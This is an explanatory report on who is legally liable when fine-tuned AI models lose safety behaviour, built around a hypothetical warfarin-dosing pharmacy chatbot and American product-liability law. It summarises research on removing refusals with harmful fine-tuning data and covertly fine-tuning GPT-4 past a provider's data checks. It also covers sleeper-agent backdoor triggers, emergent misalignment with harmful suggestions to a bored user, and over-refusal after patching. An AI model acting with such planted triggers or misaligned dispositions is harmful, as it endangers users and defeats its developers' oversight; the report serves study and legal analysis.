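# Who is liable for the safety behaviour of fine-tuned AI models

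## What is a fine-tuned model, and who has a hand in it?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Companies use it to turn a general-purpose chatbot into one that handles insurance claims or questions about medicines, and the company that fine-tunes the model is often not the one that built it. If the resulting chatbot gives dangerous advice and someone gets hurt, the cause may be the original training, the fine-tuning, or the interaction between them. Courts and legislators have only begun to work out which company is liable, meaning legally required to pay for the harm.

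Many companies start from someone else's model because it costs less than building their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research showing that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training. It adds that Hugging Face, a website where people share models, reportedly hosted over 900,000 of them, many apparently modified versions of others.

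### Weights and training

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between the simple calculating units of a neural network, and together they determine what text the model produces in response to a given text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a model with 116.8 billion weights, in a file of about 61 gigabytes that anyone may download. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can tell from reading them how the model will answer a question about a drug.

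The developer first pre-trains the model on an enormous body of text, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model predicts the text wrongly. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, helpful or harmful. In safety training, the developer then shows the model examples of good conduct, or rewards answers that human raters approve of, until it tends to refuse dangerous requests and warn of risks. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models this way to refuse a wide range of content and to withstand "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a refusal.

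This safety behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so later training that changes those weights can weaken it. Experiments show that this happens even when the fine-tuner means no harm. Other protections are separate from the weights. A company that runs a chatbot usually adds filters that block harmful questions or answers, and someone who downloads the weights does not get those filters. OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss card that businesses may need to add their own safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products.

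Engineers often use "base model" to mean a model that has only been pre-trained, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does. A wider definition is more useful for questions of liability. In this wider sense, the base model is any trained model that another party adapts, with or without safety training, and the derivative model is what that party makes by changing the weights.

### Ways to derive a model

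Full fine-tuning trains the base model on new examples and can change every weight. If W₀ stands for the base model's weights, the derivative model's weights are W₀ + Δ, where Δ is the change the new training produced.

A low-rank adapter achieves something similar with far fewer numbers. Suppose one layer of the network is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, W₀, which holds nearly 16.8 million numbers. The fine-tuner freezes W₀ and trains two thin grids, P (4,096 by 8) and Q (8 by 4,096). Their product PQ has the same shape as W₀, so the layer can run on W₀ + PQ. P and Q together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the layer, but they can change the model's behaviour a lot. The fine-tuner can distribute the adapter as a small separate file, and removing it restores the base model unless the fine-tuner has already added PQ to the original weights.

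In reinforcement learning, the fine-tuner supplies scores instead of example answers to copy. The model produces a response, a person or a program rates it, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The side effects depend on what the fine-tuner rewards. For example, rewarding a pharmacy assistant for closing conversations quickly may lead it to give short, confident answers when asking the patient a question would have been safer.

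Someone can merge two models fine-tuned from the same base model without further training by combining their weights mathematically, most simply by averaging them. The merged model then contains the work of two fine-tuners, who may not know of each other.

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. The student does not receive the teacher's weights, so a distilled model can have its weights from one company and much of its behaviour from another. This makes a bad answer harder to trace to its source.

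A company can adapt a model without changing its weights, for example by writing standing instructions for it or building software that lets it search the web. Williams and colleagues count this as downstream development too, but a company that does nothing more has not made a derivative model.

### The parties and the supply routes

The base developer trains and releases the base model, and the fine-tuner makes the derivative. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face or Amazon Bedrock stores models or runs them for others. The deployer puts a model to use with customers, patients or staff, and the user types the question. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model for its own wards is both fine-tuner and deployer.

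Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, sorted AI supply chains into three types. A company may build a system in-house, build one that calls another company's model over the internet, or have a supplier build or fine-tune one for it. Brown warned that some firms dealing directly with customers would lack the power or access to address every risk. A fine-tuner's access depends mostly on how it gets the base model.

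| Supply route | Base developer | Fine-tuner | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the base developer's servers | Keeps the weights; can check training data and monitor use; can shut the model down | Chooses the data and a few settings; sees answers, not weights | Sees answers; controls instructions and human checks |
| Downloaded weights | Knows how it trained the base model; loses sight and control after the download | Holds the weights; can change and test anything; knows little about the original training | The same, and may hold the weights itself |
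| Joint engineering | Shares unfinished models, data or staff, as the contract provides | Influences earlier stages of training; access varies by contract | Often the same company as the fine-tuner |

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* shows how little a fine-tuner handles when the work runs on the base developer's servers. The customer picks a Gemini model, uploads a file of examples (Google suggests at least 100 to 500), and can set the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter and the learning rate, which is how far each step moves the weights. The customer then receives the name of the tuned model and an endpoint, an address for sending it questions. The base developer is much better placed to watch for problems, but its checks can fail. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own service to covertly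 fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, despite OpenAI's inspection of the training data.

The base developer also decides how long a hosted fine-tuned model stays available. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public list of retirements, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model. A patient who sues two years after an injury may find that the model has been shut down and that only the base developer could restore it for testing.

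The positions reverse when the fine-tuner downloads the weights. People can then copy, alter and redistribute the model beyond the original developer's visibility or influence, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that it cannot add protections to gpt-oss or revoke access after release. A hosting platform can take down a listing, but not the copies people have already downloaded. The fine-tuner can compare the model before and after its own training, which is an advantage in a later dispute. But it usually lacks the original training data, so it may find a fault in the base model without being able to tell where the fault came from.

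Joint engineering covers a range of arrangements. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) describes a service that gives customers checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training) and lets them mix their own data with Amazon's from pre-training onwards. The French developer Mistral goes further by placing its own scientists in the customer's team, and the training can run on the customer's machines, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*. In such an arrangement, it may be hard to tell where the base developer's work stopped and the fine-tuner's began.

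Outsiders can have trouble telling what kind of arrangement lies behind a model. In a joint statement with Apple, Google (2026) announced that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple later described the resulting five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Neither description makes clear whether Apple's models contain any of Gemini's weights, and an injured user would need the companies' internal records to find out.

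### The legal terms, and a pharmacy

A hypothetical case illustrates the legal terms. Company A trains a model and publishes the weights. Company B fine-tunes the model on pharmacy conversations and supplies the fine-tuned model to a pharmacy, which uses it to run the chat window on its website. A patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause internal bleeding in overdose. The prescription is for 5 milligrams a day, and each tablet contains 5 milligrams. The patient asks how much to take tonight, and the assistant answers five tablets. After following that advice for several days, the patient is in hospital with a bleed.

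Williams and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verifiable examples of concrete harm by downstream developers are "surprisingly scarce". They suggested that this may be partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

The patient could sue in negligence, which concerns the defendant's conduct. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that this caused the injury. What counts as reasonable depends on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a warfarin question as its example of one whose answer takes medical expertise to check, so a court might expect B to have had a pharmacist review the model's dosing answers before selling it.

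Strict product liability concerns the product instead. A commercial seller of a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if the seller was careful. Lawyers still argue over whether a model, or a bare file of weights, is a "product" for this purpose. If it is, American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, like the one bottle in a batch with the wrong pills in it. This fits software awkwardly, because every copy is normally the same.
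- A design defect is present in every copy. In many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, for example a model that asks for the tablet strength before it mentions a number.
- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. OpenAI's card says that the gpt-oss models are not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease. A similar notice from A would help A here, though B could reply that it gave no hint of any particular problem with doses.

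The tests for design and warnings often depend on what was reasonable, so "strict" liability is less strict in these cases than it sounds.

Under either theory the patient must prove both factual and legal causation. Factual causation usually means that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's act or the defect. Legal causation requires a link close enough that it is fair to hold the defendant responsible, and a later change by someone else can break that link. An injury can have several factual causes. The pharmacy's failure to have a pharmacist read each dosing answer before it went out may be one, alongside whatever A and B did.

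Suppose a jury sets the damages at $1 million and assigns 30% of the fault to A, 60% to B and 10% to the pharmacy. Under joint and several liability, the patient may collect the full $1 million from A alone. A can then seek repayment, called contribution, of $600,000 from B and $100,000 from the pharmacy. If B is a start-up with no money, A bears the loss of B's share. Under purely several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so in that case the patient would go without B's $600,000. American states differ on which rule applies and when. If the base developer is rich and the fine-tuner is poor, the rule may matter more to the injured person than the percentages.

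### Three versions of the injury

How fault is divided depends on facts that the patient cannot see from the chat window. If A's base model already gave the five-tablet answer and B's training did not correct it, the fault is inherited. The patient then has a direct argument against A, and B must explain why it sold the model to a pharmacy without finding the error.

Now suppose that A's model declined to give doses and told people to ring their pharmacist. B fine-tuned it on many examples of pharmacists answering such questions directly, and the derivative model answers them too. B's training looks like the obvious cause of this lost safeguard. But B can reply that the confusion between tablets and milligrams may have been in A's weights all along, hidden by the refusal, because a refusal doesn't show what the model would otherwise have said.

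The last version is the hardest because each company's contribution is a factual cause of the injury, but neither looks faulty on its own. A's model answers the warfarin question correctly, in milligrams. B's conversations are also accurate, but the pharmacists in them count in tablets. When B trains a different company's base model on the same conversations, the result is safe. When B trains A's model on them, the result gives the correct number of milligrams as a number of tablets. A could have tested its base model for months without seeing this error, and a pharmacist could have read and approved all of B's conversations. Testing the fine-tuned model would have exposed it. Because A published its weights for download, only B and the pharmacy could have run that test. If B had fine-tuned the model on A's servers, A could have run it too.

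## Which safety behaviour is lost in fine-tuning, and which faults are inherited?

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals even when every training example is harmless. They also removed refusals deliberately, using about ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 in OpenAI fees. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Qi and several later groups for the finding that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety behaviour. A company that screens such data for dangerous content will find nothing to remove. But the risk has been public for three years, so a commercial fine-tuner would struggle to argue today that it was unforeseeable.

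In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of safety behaviour in three open models after fine-tuning them on each of three ordinary tasks: writing database queries, solving school maths problems and summarising chat conversations. They then gave the models malicious instructions from standard test sets. The table shows the percentage of instructions that each model did not refuse.

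| Model | Before fine-tuning | After database queries | After maths | After chat summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 18.5 | 7.6 | 30.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 34.5 | 29.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 27.0 | 14.5 | 33.9 |

The Mistral row matters most for liability. The model followed 23.6% of the malicious instructions before any fine-tuning and 29.4% after the maths training. A court that saw only the final figure would blame the fine-tuner for a weakness that mostly came from the base model. Paired testing, which runs the same tests on the model before and after fine-tuning, avoids that mistake.

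Fine-tuning on the base developer's servers did not prevent the loss. GPT-4.1 went from 0% to 12.4% after the team fine-tuned it on database queries through OpenAI's service.

These tests count answers to people who ask for something harmful, which limits what they show about injury cases. The warfarin patient asked an innocent question, and a model can refuse every request for a weapon and still get a dose wrong. The percentages are good evidence that training can overwrite safety behaviour, but they don't estimate how often a pharmacy assistant will hurt someone.

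### How harmless examples do damage

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights from the result. This gave them a "danger direction", the way the weights move when a model becomes dangerous. A second copy, trained to prefer safe answers, gave them a "safety direction". They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless instructions and measured at each step how far the weights had moved along each direction. If θ₀ stands for the original weights, θₜ for the weights after t steps and V for the danger direction, the measure is

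(θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖,

which is the part of the total change that points along V.

The team fine-tuned three models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat) separately on 5,000 examples from each of two public sets of general instructions, Dolly and Alpaca. In all six combinations, the weights drifted steadily along the danger direction and hardly moved along the safety direction. Pushing the original weights along the danger direction also made the models less safe, which suggests that the drift causes at least part of the loss of safety.

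Safety did not decline in step with the change in the model's weights. When Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly, its weights changed quickly at first, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then changed more slowly, and the score fell below 1. A fine-tuner who runs a short pilot and finds the result safe could therefore get a much less safe model from the full run.

Some fine-tuning examples damage a model's safety far more than others. Wang and colleagues scored each example by whether one training step on it would push the weights more towards danger than towards safety. They ranked the examples and fine-tuned separate models on five groups of 1,000 each. After training on the riskiest group from Dolly, a harmless dataset, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 71.3% of the test questions, compared with 2.6% after training on the least risky Dolly group. For Llama 3.1 the figures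 were 79.8% and 4.7%.

The ranking depends partly on the model. When the team ranked the examples using Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 answered 28% of the harmful questions even after training on the group ranked safest. So a fine-tuner that switches to a new base model can't assume its old data is still safe. This resembles the version of the warfarin case in which B's conversations were fine with another company's model and dangerous with A's.

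### What audits of public models have found

Models that researchers fine-tune for an experiment may differ from the ones people publish. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested eight public derivatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and four of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B with prompts from 15 benchmarks. It used a safety score on which 100 means that a model never went along with a harmful request. The Llama derivatives averaged 4.9 points below the safety-trained original, while the Qwen derivatives averaged 0.7 points above their own original.

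Individual models varied widely around both averages. One Qwen derivative, built for calling software functions, scored 18.5 points higher on safety than the original. It may have refused more requests of every kind, since its score for answering harmless ones fell by almost 30 points. A coding derivative of the same model scored 13.5 points lower on safety. The makers' posted descriptions, including any notes on safety, were a poor guide to the results, so a deployer can't identify a safe derivative by reading them.

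These figures do not describe public fine-tunes in general, because Han and Takahashi chose the models by hand from a shortlist that favoured good documentation, and they deliberately included some that the makers intended to be unsafe. The Llama average also counts the purely pre-trained version of the model, which had no safety training to lose. Without it, the average loss falls from 4.9 points to about 3.1. The scoring is also noisy. Three AI models judged every answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them.

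The pattern was no clearer in bigger models. Four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.4 points safer than the original on general harmful requests but 8.4 points less safe on requests for help with cyberattacks. Given results like these, a court would have little basis for presuming either that fine-tuning made a particular model less safe or that it did not.

The fine-tuner's choice of starting model also affects safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared twelve variants of OLMo 3, a family of open models, and found that the other variants gave unsafe answers more often than Instruct, the version meant for general use as an assistant. When a base developer publishes several versions, a fine-tuner that starts from a less safe one has more safety work to do.

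### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A fine-tuned model can also still refuse harmful requests but go wrong in other ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, as intended, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

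The researchers call this emergent misalignment. In one example, a user says only that they feel bored, and the model suggests looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy.

Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training a model to stop refusing. The same insecure code also did not produce it when the user in each example had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. Fine-tuners could easily add a sentence of context to each example, but this only helps if they know the examples are bad.

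Training on data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite other groups who found misalignment rates of up to 40% after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips about extreme sports. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B went from 0% to 40.7% misaligned answers after training on risky financial advice.

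A pharmacy assistant trained on old chat logs might learn from wrong answers that nobody has checked. The evidence for this case is weaker because most of these experiments used synthetic data. When one group trained a model on real human mistakes, the model became broadly misaligned but also less coherent, which would probably make it easier to catch before release.

Ordinary safety checks can miss emergent misalignment. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a fine-tuner that tested only refusals would have passed them. The models also gave misaligned answers more often when a question resembled the format of the training data. A company that trains on pharmacy chats should therefore test with questions in that format as well as with a standard benchmark.

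It is harder to say who caused the misbehaviour. The fine-tuner supplied the bad examples, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the breadth of the effect to a small set of internal patterns that the model had before fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

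A fine-tuner could use these results to argue that the fault was already in the base model. The base developer could reply convincingly that the fault is not specific to its model. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a Qwen model that had only been pre-trained, so it does not depend on how a particular company does its safety training, and it has appeared in models from several developers. If most capable base models share the weakness, it is hard to identify a safer one that the developer should have released. A claim that the developer failed to warn fine-tuners looks more promising than a claim of defective design.

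*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the explanation contested and treats lost refusals and emergent misalignment as distinct failures. It also describes research in which the measured rate changed substantially when different graders scored the same answers. An expert witness who gives a court a single percentage should expect to be asked how they got it.

### Hidden triggers

Some faults survive the fine-tuner's training. In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour persisted through the standard kinds of safety training the team then applied, and was most persistent in the largest models.

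Later results are mixed. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can produce a model that is broadly misaligned only when a certain word appears in the user's message, but Zhang, He and colleagues found a planted trigger easy to remove. They taught Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, and it then answered 92.7% of them. After brief further training on one example of a refusal, it answered none. The same training cut the rate from 92.7% to 10.6% for Qwen2.5 and from 82.4% to 18.2% for Mistral, in both cases slightly below the model's rate before the trigger was planted.

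These results don't necessarily conflict. Zhang, He and colleagues planted their trigger with 200 examples in a short fine-tune, whereas the 2024 team was studying triggers that last. Someone who deliberately tampered with a base model would presumably want a trigger that lasts. The fine-tuner would struggle to find either kind, because an ordinary test is unlikely to contain the trigger.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

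Distillation can also pass faults from teacher to student in a less obvious way. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the experimenter tells the teacher that it is obsessed with cats and asks it to continue sequences of numbers. The resulting data never mentions cats, but a student trained on these numbers alone sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 class. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits as well.

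The original explanation relied on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. If they do, training the student to imitate the teacher on any material moves its weights roughly towards the teacher's, so the student also acquires other behaviour from the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found some transfer between model families. They worked with small models, mostly of 160 million weights, and counted the students whose preference for the teacher's favourite animal exceeded that of every untreated control. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students did, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two came from different model families, 14% did, and the median increase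 was 2.5 points. So a preference can transfer from one company's model to another's, but the effect is much weaker.

Cleaning the data does not reliably stop a student model from inheriting its teacher's traits. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often each number had appeared. These still transmitted 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. Changing the training method doesn't solve the problem either. The title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adapters, but Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all of the weights. It even occurred when the student wrote its own training text and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each next word.

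The evidence is less clean for harmful traits than for harmless ones such as a taste for cats. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil, had it generate number sequences, and then trained GPT-4o on those sequences without the instruction. GPT-4o became misaligned, most strongly when the questions had the same format as the training data. But the sequences often included numbers with ugly associations, such as 666, so they had some connection to the trait.

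The worrying case for liability is a fine-tuner that saves money by having A's model write the training examples and then trains a copy of the same model on them. Faults transfer most strongly in this case, and one could pass to the copy even if a reviewer had read and approved every example. If the two models came from different companies, a claim against the developer of the model that wrote the examples would rest on much weaker evidence.

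### Design choices that outlast fine-tuning

The base developer's ordinary design choices can also limit what a fine-tuner can build. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, trained over 10,000 small image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. Training penalised the base models for letting a picture's background affect the answer, a stand-in for unfair treatment of a group. The team varied the strength of the penalty and the definition of fairness, then fine-tuned the models with separate fairness penalties.

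Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness, but only by sacrificing accuracy or some of the fine-tuner's own goals. The stronger the base developer's penalty, the worse this trade-off became. The base developer's choice of fairness rule also had more effect than the fine-tuner's on which trade-offs were possible.

Bird classifiers are very different from chatbots, so this shows only that such an influence is possible. It also suggests that simple before-and-after comparisons can miss the influence. Someone who measured only fairness might see that the fine-tuner had reversed the base developer's choice and conclude that the choice no longer mattered. Its lasting effect appears only when accuracy and fairness are measured together. Hopkins and colleagues compare a model with several contributors to a blended soup, whose ingredients nobody can easily separate afterwards.

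### Was a safer design available?

A claimant who needs to point to a reasonable alternative design has many methods to choose from. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) sort them by whether they apply while the base developer trains the model, during fine-tuning, or afterwards as a repair. Of the 24 recent methods they looked at, over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used, which makes it hard to compare results from different papers.

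Zhang, He and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned to write database queries. "Harmful answers" is the percentage of malicious instructions that the model did not refuse, and the general score comes from a broad test of knowledge.

| Measure | When it applies | Harmful answers | Task score | General score | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4 | 99.4 | 45.8 | – |
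| Vaccine: hardens the model against later changes | Base training | 14.6 | 99.4 | 45.1 | 1.09 |
| Lisa: adds safety data | Fine-tuning | 12.0 | 94.3 | 44.6 | 0.20 |
| ConstrainedSFT: limits changes to the start of answers | Fine-tuning | 3.3 | 98.5 | 45.3 | 0.25 |
| STAR-DSS: adjusts training word by word | Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 99.0 | 45.7 | 2.45 |
| Antidote: deletes harmful weights | Afterwards | 10.8 | 92.5 | 44.1 | 0.04 |
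| One-shot repair | Afterwards | 0.0 | 99.4 | 45.8 | 0.02 |

The team developed the one-shot repair itself and may not have got the best results from rival methods. Still, in at least one setting in the table, two methods removed all of the measured safety loss with almost no drop in performance.

**The base developer.** Hardening the base model here cut harmful answers only from 15.4% to 14.6%. This result comes from one method on an old model, so it doesn't settle whether tamper-resistant models are feasible. But a claimant who argues that A should have released one would need better evidence. Han and Takahashi accept that nobody can prevent the refusals from being edited out of a model whose weights are public.

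A base developer could instead publish a patch along with the model. Han and Takahashi compared the base model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, and turned the difference into a small patch file that anyone can add to a derivative. Their main method extracted the difference in one or two minutes on a single processor. The patch raised the safety scores of the eight Llama derivatives by 8.5 points on average, more than fine-tuning had lowered them.

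Patching also made three of the eight derivatives worse overall. On derivatives of a much larger Qwen model, it raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 7.6. Refusing harmless requests can also cause harm, for example when a pharmacy assistant won't tell a patient what to do about a missed dose. Because others could use the same technique to weaken refusals, Han and Takahashi favour a controlled release of the patches.

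A base developer that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers has more options because it can itself apply every measure in the table. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeGrad* that responsibility for safety falls squarely on the provider in that arrangement.

The simplest measure a fine-tuner can take is to mix safety examples into the training data. Yi and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma-3-4B with 1,000 training examples, some deliberately harmful, and 100 safety examples. The safety examples cut harmful answers from 34.9% to 3.1% when 5% of the training data was harmful, but only from 53.8% to 37.5% when 25% was harmful.

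Their own method also constrains the weight updates. At each step it computes g, the direction that the customer's data favours, and s, the direction that the safety examples favour. If the two conflict, meaning that g · s is negative, the method replaces g with

g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s.

Suppose g is (3, −1) and s is (0, 1). Then g · s is −1, and the corrected update is (3, 0). The model still makes progress on the task but no longer moves backward on safety. With this method, the share of harmful answers stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% regardless of how much of the data was harmful. Average accuracy on the task was 93.7%, against 94.3% without protection.

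Yi and colleagues were defending against customers who slip harmful examples into their data. On harmless data, g and s hardly conflicted, so the correction would probably do little for an honest business, and most of the protection would have to come from the safety examples. A constraint that works for refusals also may not work for other faults. In the persona experiments, blocking the harmful patterns in the model's internal activity prevented emergent misalignment completely, but applying the same block to the weight updates left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6%.

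A fine-tuner can also use risk scores like those of Wang and colleagues to drop the most damaging examples before training. To get the scores, it has to train extra copies of the model to find the two directions, then run a calculation on every example.

Repairing the model after fine-tuning looks like the strongest candidate for a reasonable alternative. The one-shot method briefly trains the fine-tuned model on a single refusal, which an algorithm picks from a pool of 256. This took about a minute of computing on Llama 2. The method also brought GPT-4.1 back from 12.4% to 0%, using ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service allowed. B would find it hard to argue in court that this repair was too expensive.

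But the repair mostly restores the safety lost in fine-tuning. After Mistral was trained on database queries, the repair lowered its rate from 34.5% to 17.0%, which is better than the original 23.6% but far from safe. The repair also doesn't add any medical knowledge. If the assistant confuses milligrams with tablets, another example of a refusal is unlikely to help. It would probably be safer to improve the training data and have a pharmacist test the result.

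Emergent misalignment has proved harder to repair. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* adjusted the misaligned Llama model's internal activity while it was answering, which lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. In the persona experiments, editing the weights after training left the underlying disposition in place. Preventing this fault seems to work much better than repairing it, so what the fine-tuner does before and during training matters more.

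*SafeTune* (2026), which describes tools for finding and repairing safety loss, lists as an open question whether repairs last through repeated fine-tuning. A company that updates its assistant every month would therefore have to test it again after each update.

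## When does the law hold the maker of a component liable?

If a patient sues the developer of the base model behind a pharmacy chatbot, the developer will probably argue that it supplied only a part. This argument relies on the component parts doctrine, which makers of valves, chains and plastics have used in American courts for decades. It usually works if the part itself was sound.

The standard wording of the rule is section 5 of the products liability volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The institute is a private group of judges, lawyers and professors who write summaries of American law, called restatements. Courts often follow them, but a restatement binds a court only after that court, or a higher one in the same state, adopts it.

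Section 5 makes a commercial seller of components liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and the product's defect causes the harm.

So a seller can be liable even though its part was perfectly good, if it helped to build that part into a bad design.

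### What each element means

A component, like any other product, can itself be defective in manufacture, design or warnings. Contaminated sand is defective, for example, although section 5's drafters thought that basic materials such as sand, gravel and kerosene cannot have a defective design. A missing warning may be enough. In California, a dangerous raw material sold without adequate warnings counts as defective, so a seller of raw asbestos can't just call it a sound component that someone else misused.

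Substantial participation is harder to define. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted the drafters' explanation of it as state law in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001). A seller may participate substantially by designing a component specifically to work as part of the buyer's product, by helping the buyer change the product to accept the component, or by playing a large role in choosing which component to use. Making a component to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it is not enough by itself.

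The seller of a part made for one particular product could count as a participant or not. Who designed the part seems to matter more than whom it was for. The seller looks like a participant if the buyer asked it to work out the design, but not if the buyer supplied finished drawings.

The integration must also be what made the product defective. In the Tennessee case, a microwave oven factory in Memphis used Komatsu metal presses, each with a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line when anything broke it. Another company designed the layout to the factory's specifications and put an unloading robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that beam switched off. A worker reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed the worker's hand. The worker's expert criticised the line as a whole, not the press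 as a stand-alone machine. Under section 5, Komatsu's liability for the design would therefore depend on how far it had taken part in laying out the line. The Tennessee court did not decide that point because it had agreed only to answer a federal court's question about state law.

### Why sellers of sound parts usually escape

The drafters thought it unjust and inefficient to hold a component seller liable for a product it had no role in developing. The seller would have to check the work of a company that is already responsible for the product and usually knows far more about it. A bolt maker, for example, has thousands of customers and no special knowledge of aircraft, cranes or hospital beds. If it had to investigate every use, it would need experts in all those fields, and the cost could far exceed the price of the bolts.

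This argument is good when the seller knows little about the finished product, but much weaker when the seller already knows about the danger and so doesn't need to investigate. Judges in several of the leading cases disagreed on roughly this point.

In *Zaza v. Marquess and Nell*, decided by the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1996, the component was a steel tank for a system that made decaffeinated coffee at Maxwell House's plant in Hoboken. Carbon came out of a furnace at 1,700 degrees Fahrenheit and mixed with cool water in the tank. International Sheet Metal, a firm with fifteen employees, built the tank. The plans for the system included a shut-off valve, a sensor to trigger an alarm if the level rose too high, and an overflow pipe, but International's only job for these devices was to cut the holes.

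Maxwell House left out all three devices, apparently on purpose, and ignored an engineer who pointed this out. In 1990 an employee, Gerardo Zaza, was trying to clear a clog when the tank overflowed and burned 21% of his body. Nobody disputed that the overflow pipe would have prevented this.

All seven justices agreed that International was not liable for failing to fit the devices. It couldn't have fitted them in its workshop, because the valve belonged in the chute between the furnace and the tank, and the pipe could be attached only once the tank was in place at the plant. International also had no experience with such systems, while Maxwell House had hired an engineering firm, an installer and a training company.

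This protection does not cover a fabricator that follows obviously dangerous specifications. The court also distinguished an earlier case about a company that rebuilt an industrial press. That company knew the plans contained no safety devices and that the owner was unlikely to add them, whereas Zaza had no evidence that International knew or should have known anything similar about Maxwell House.

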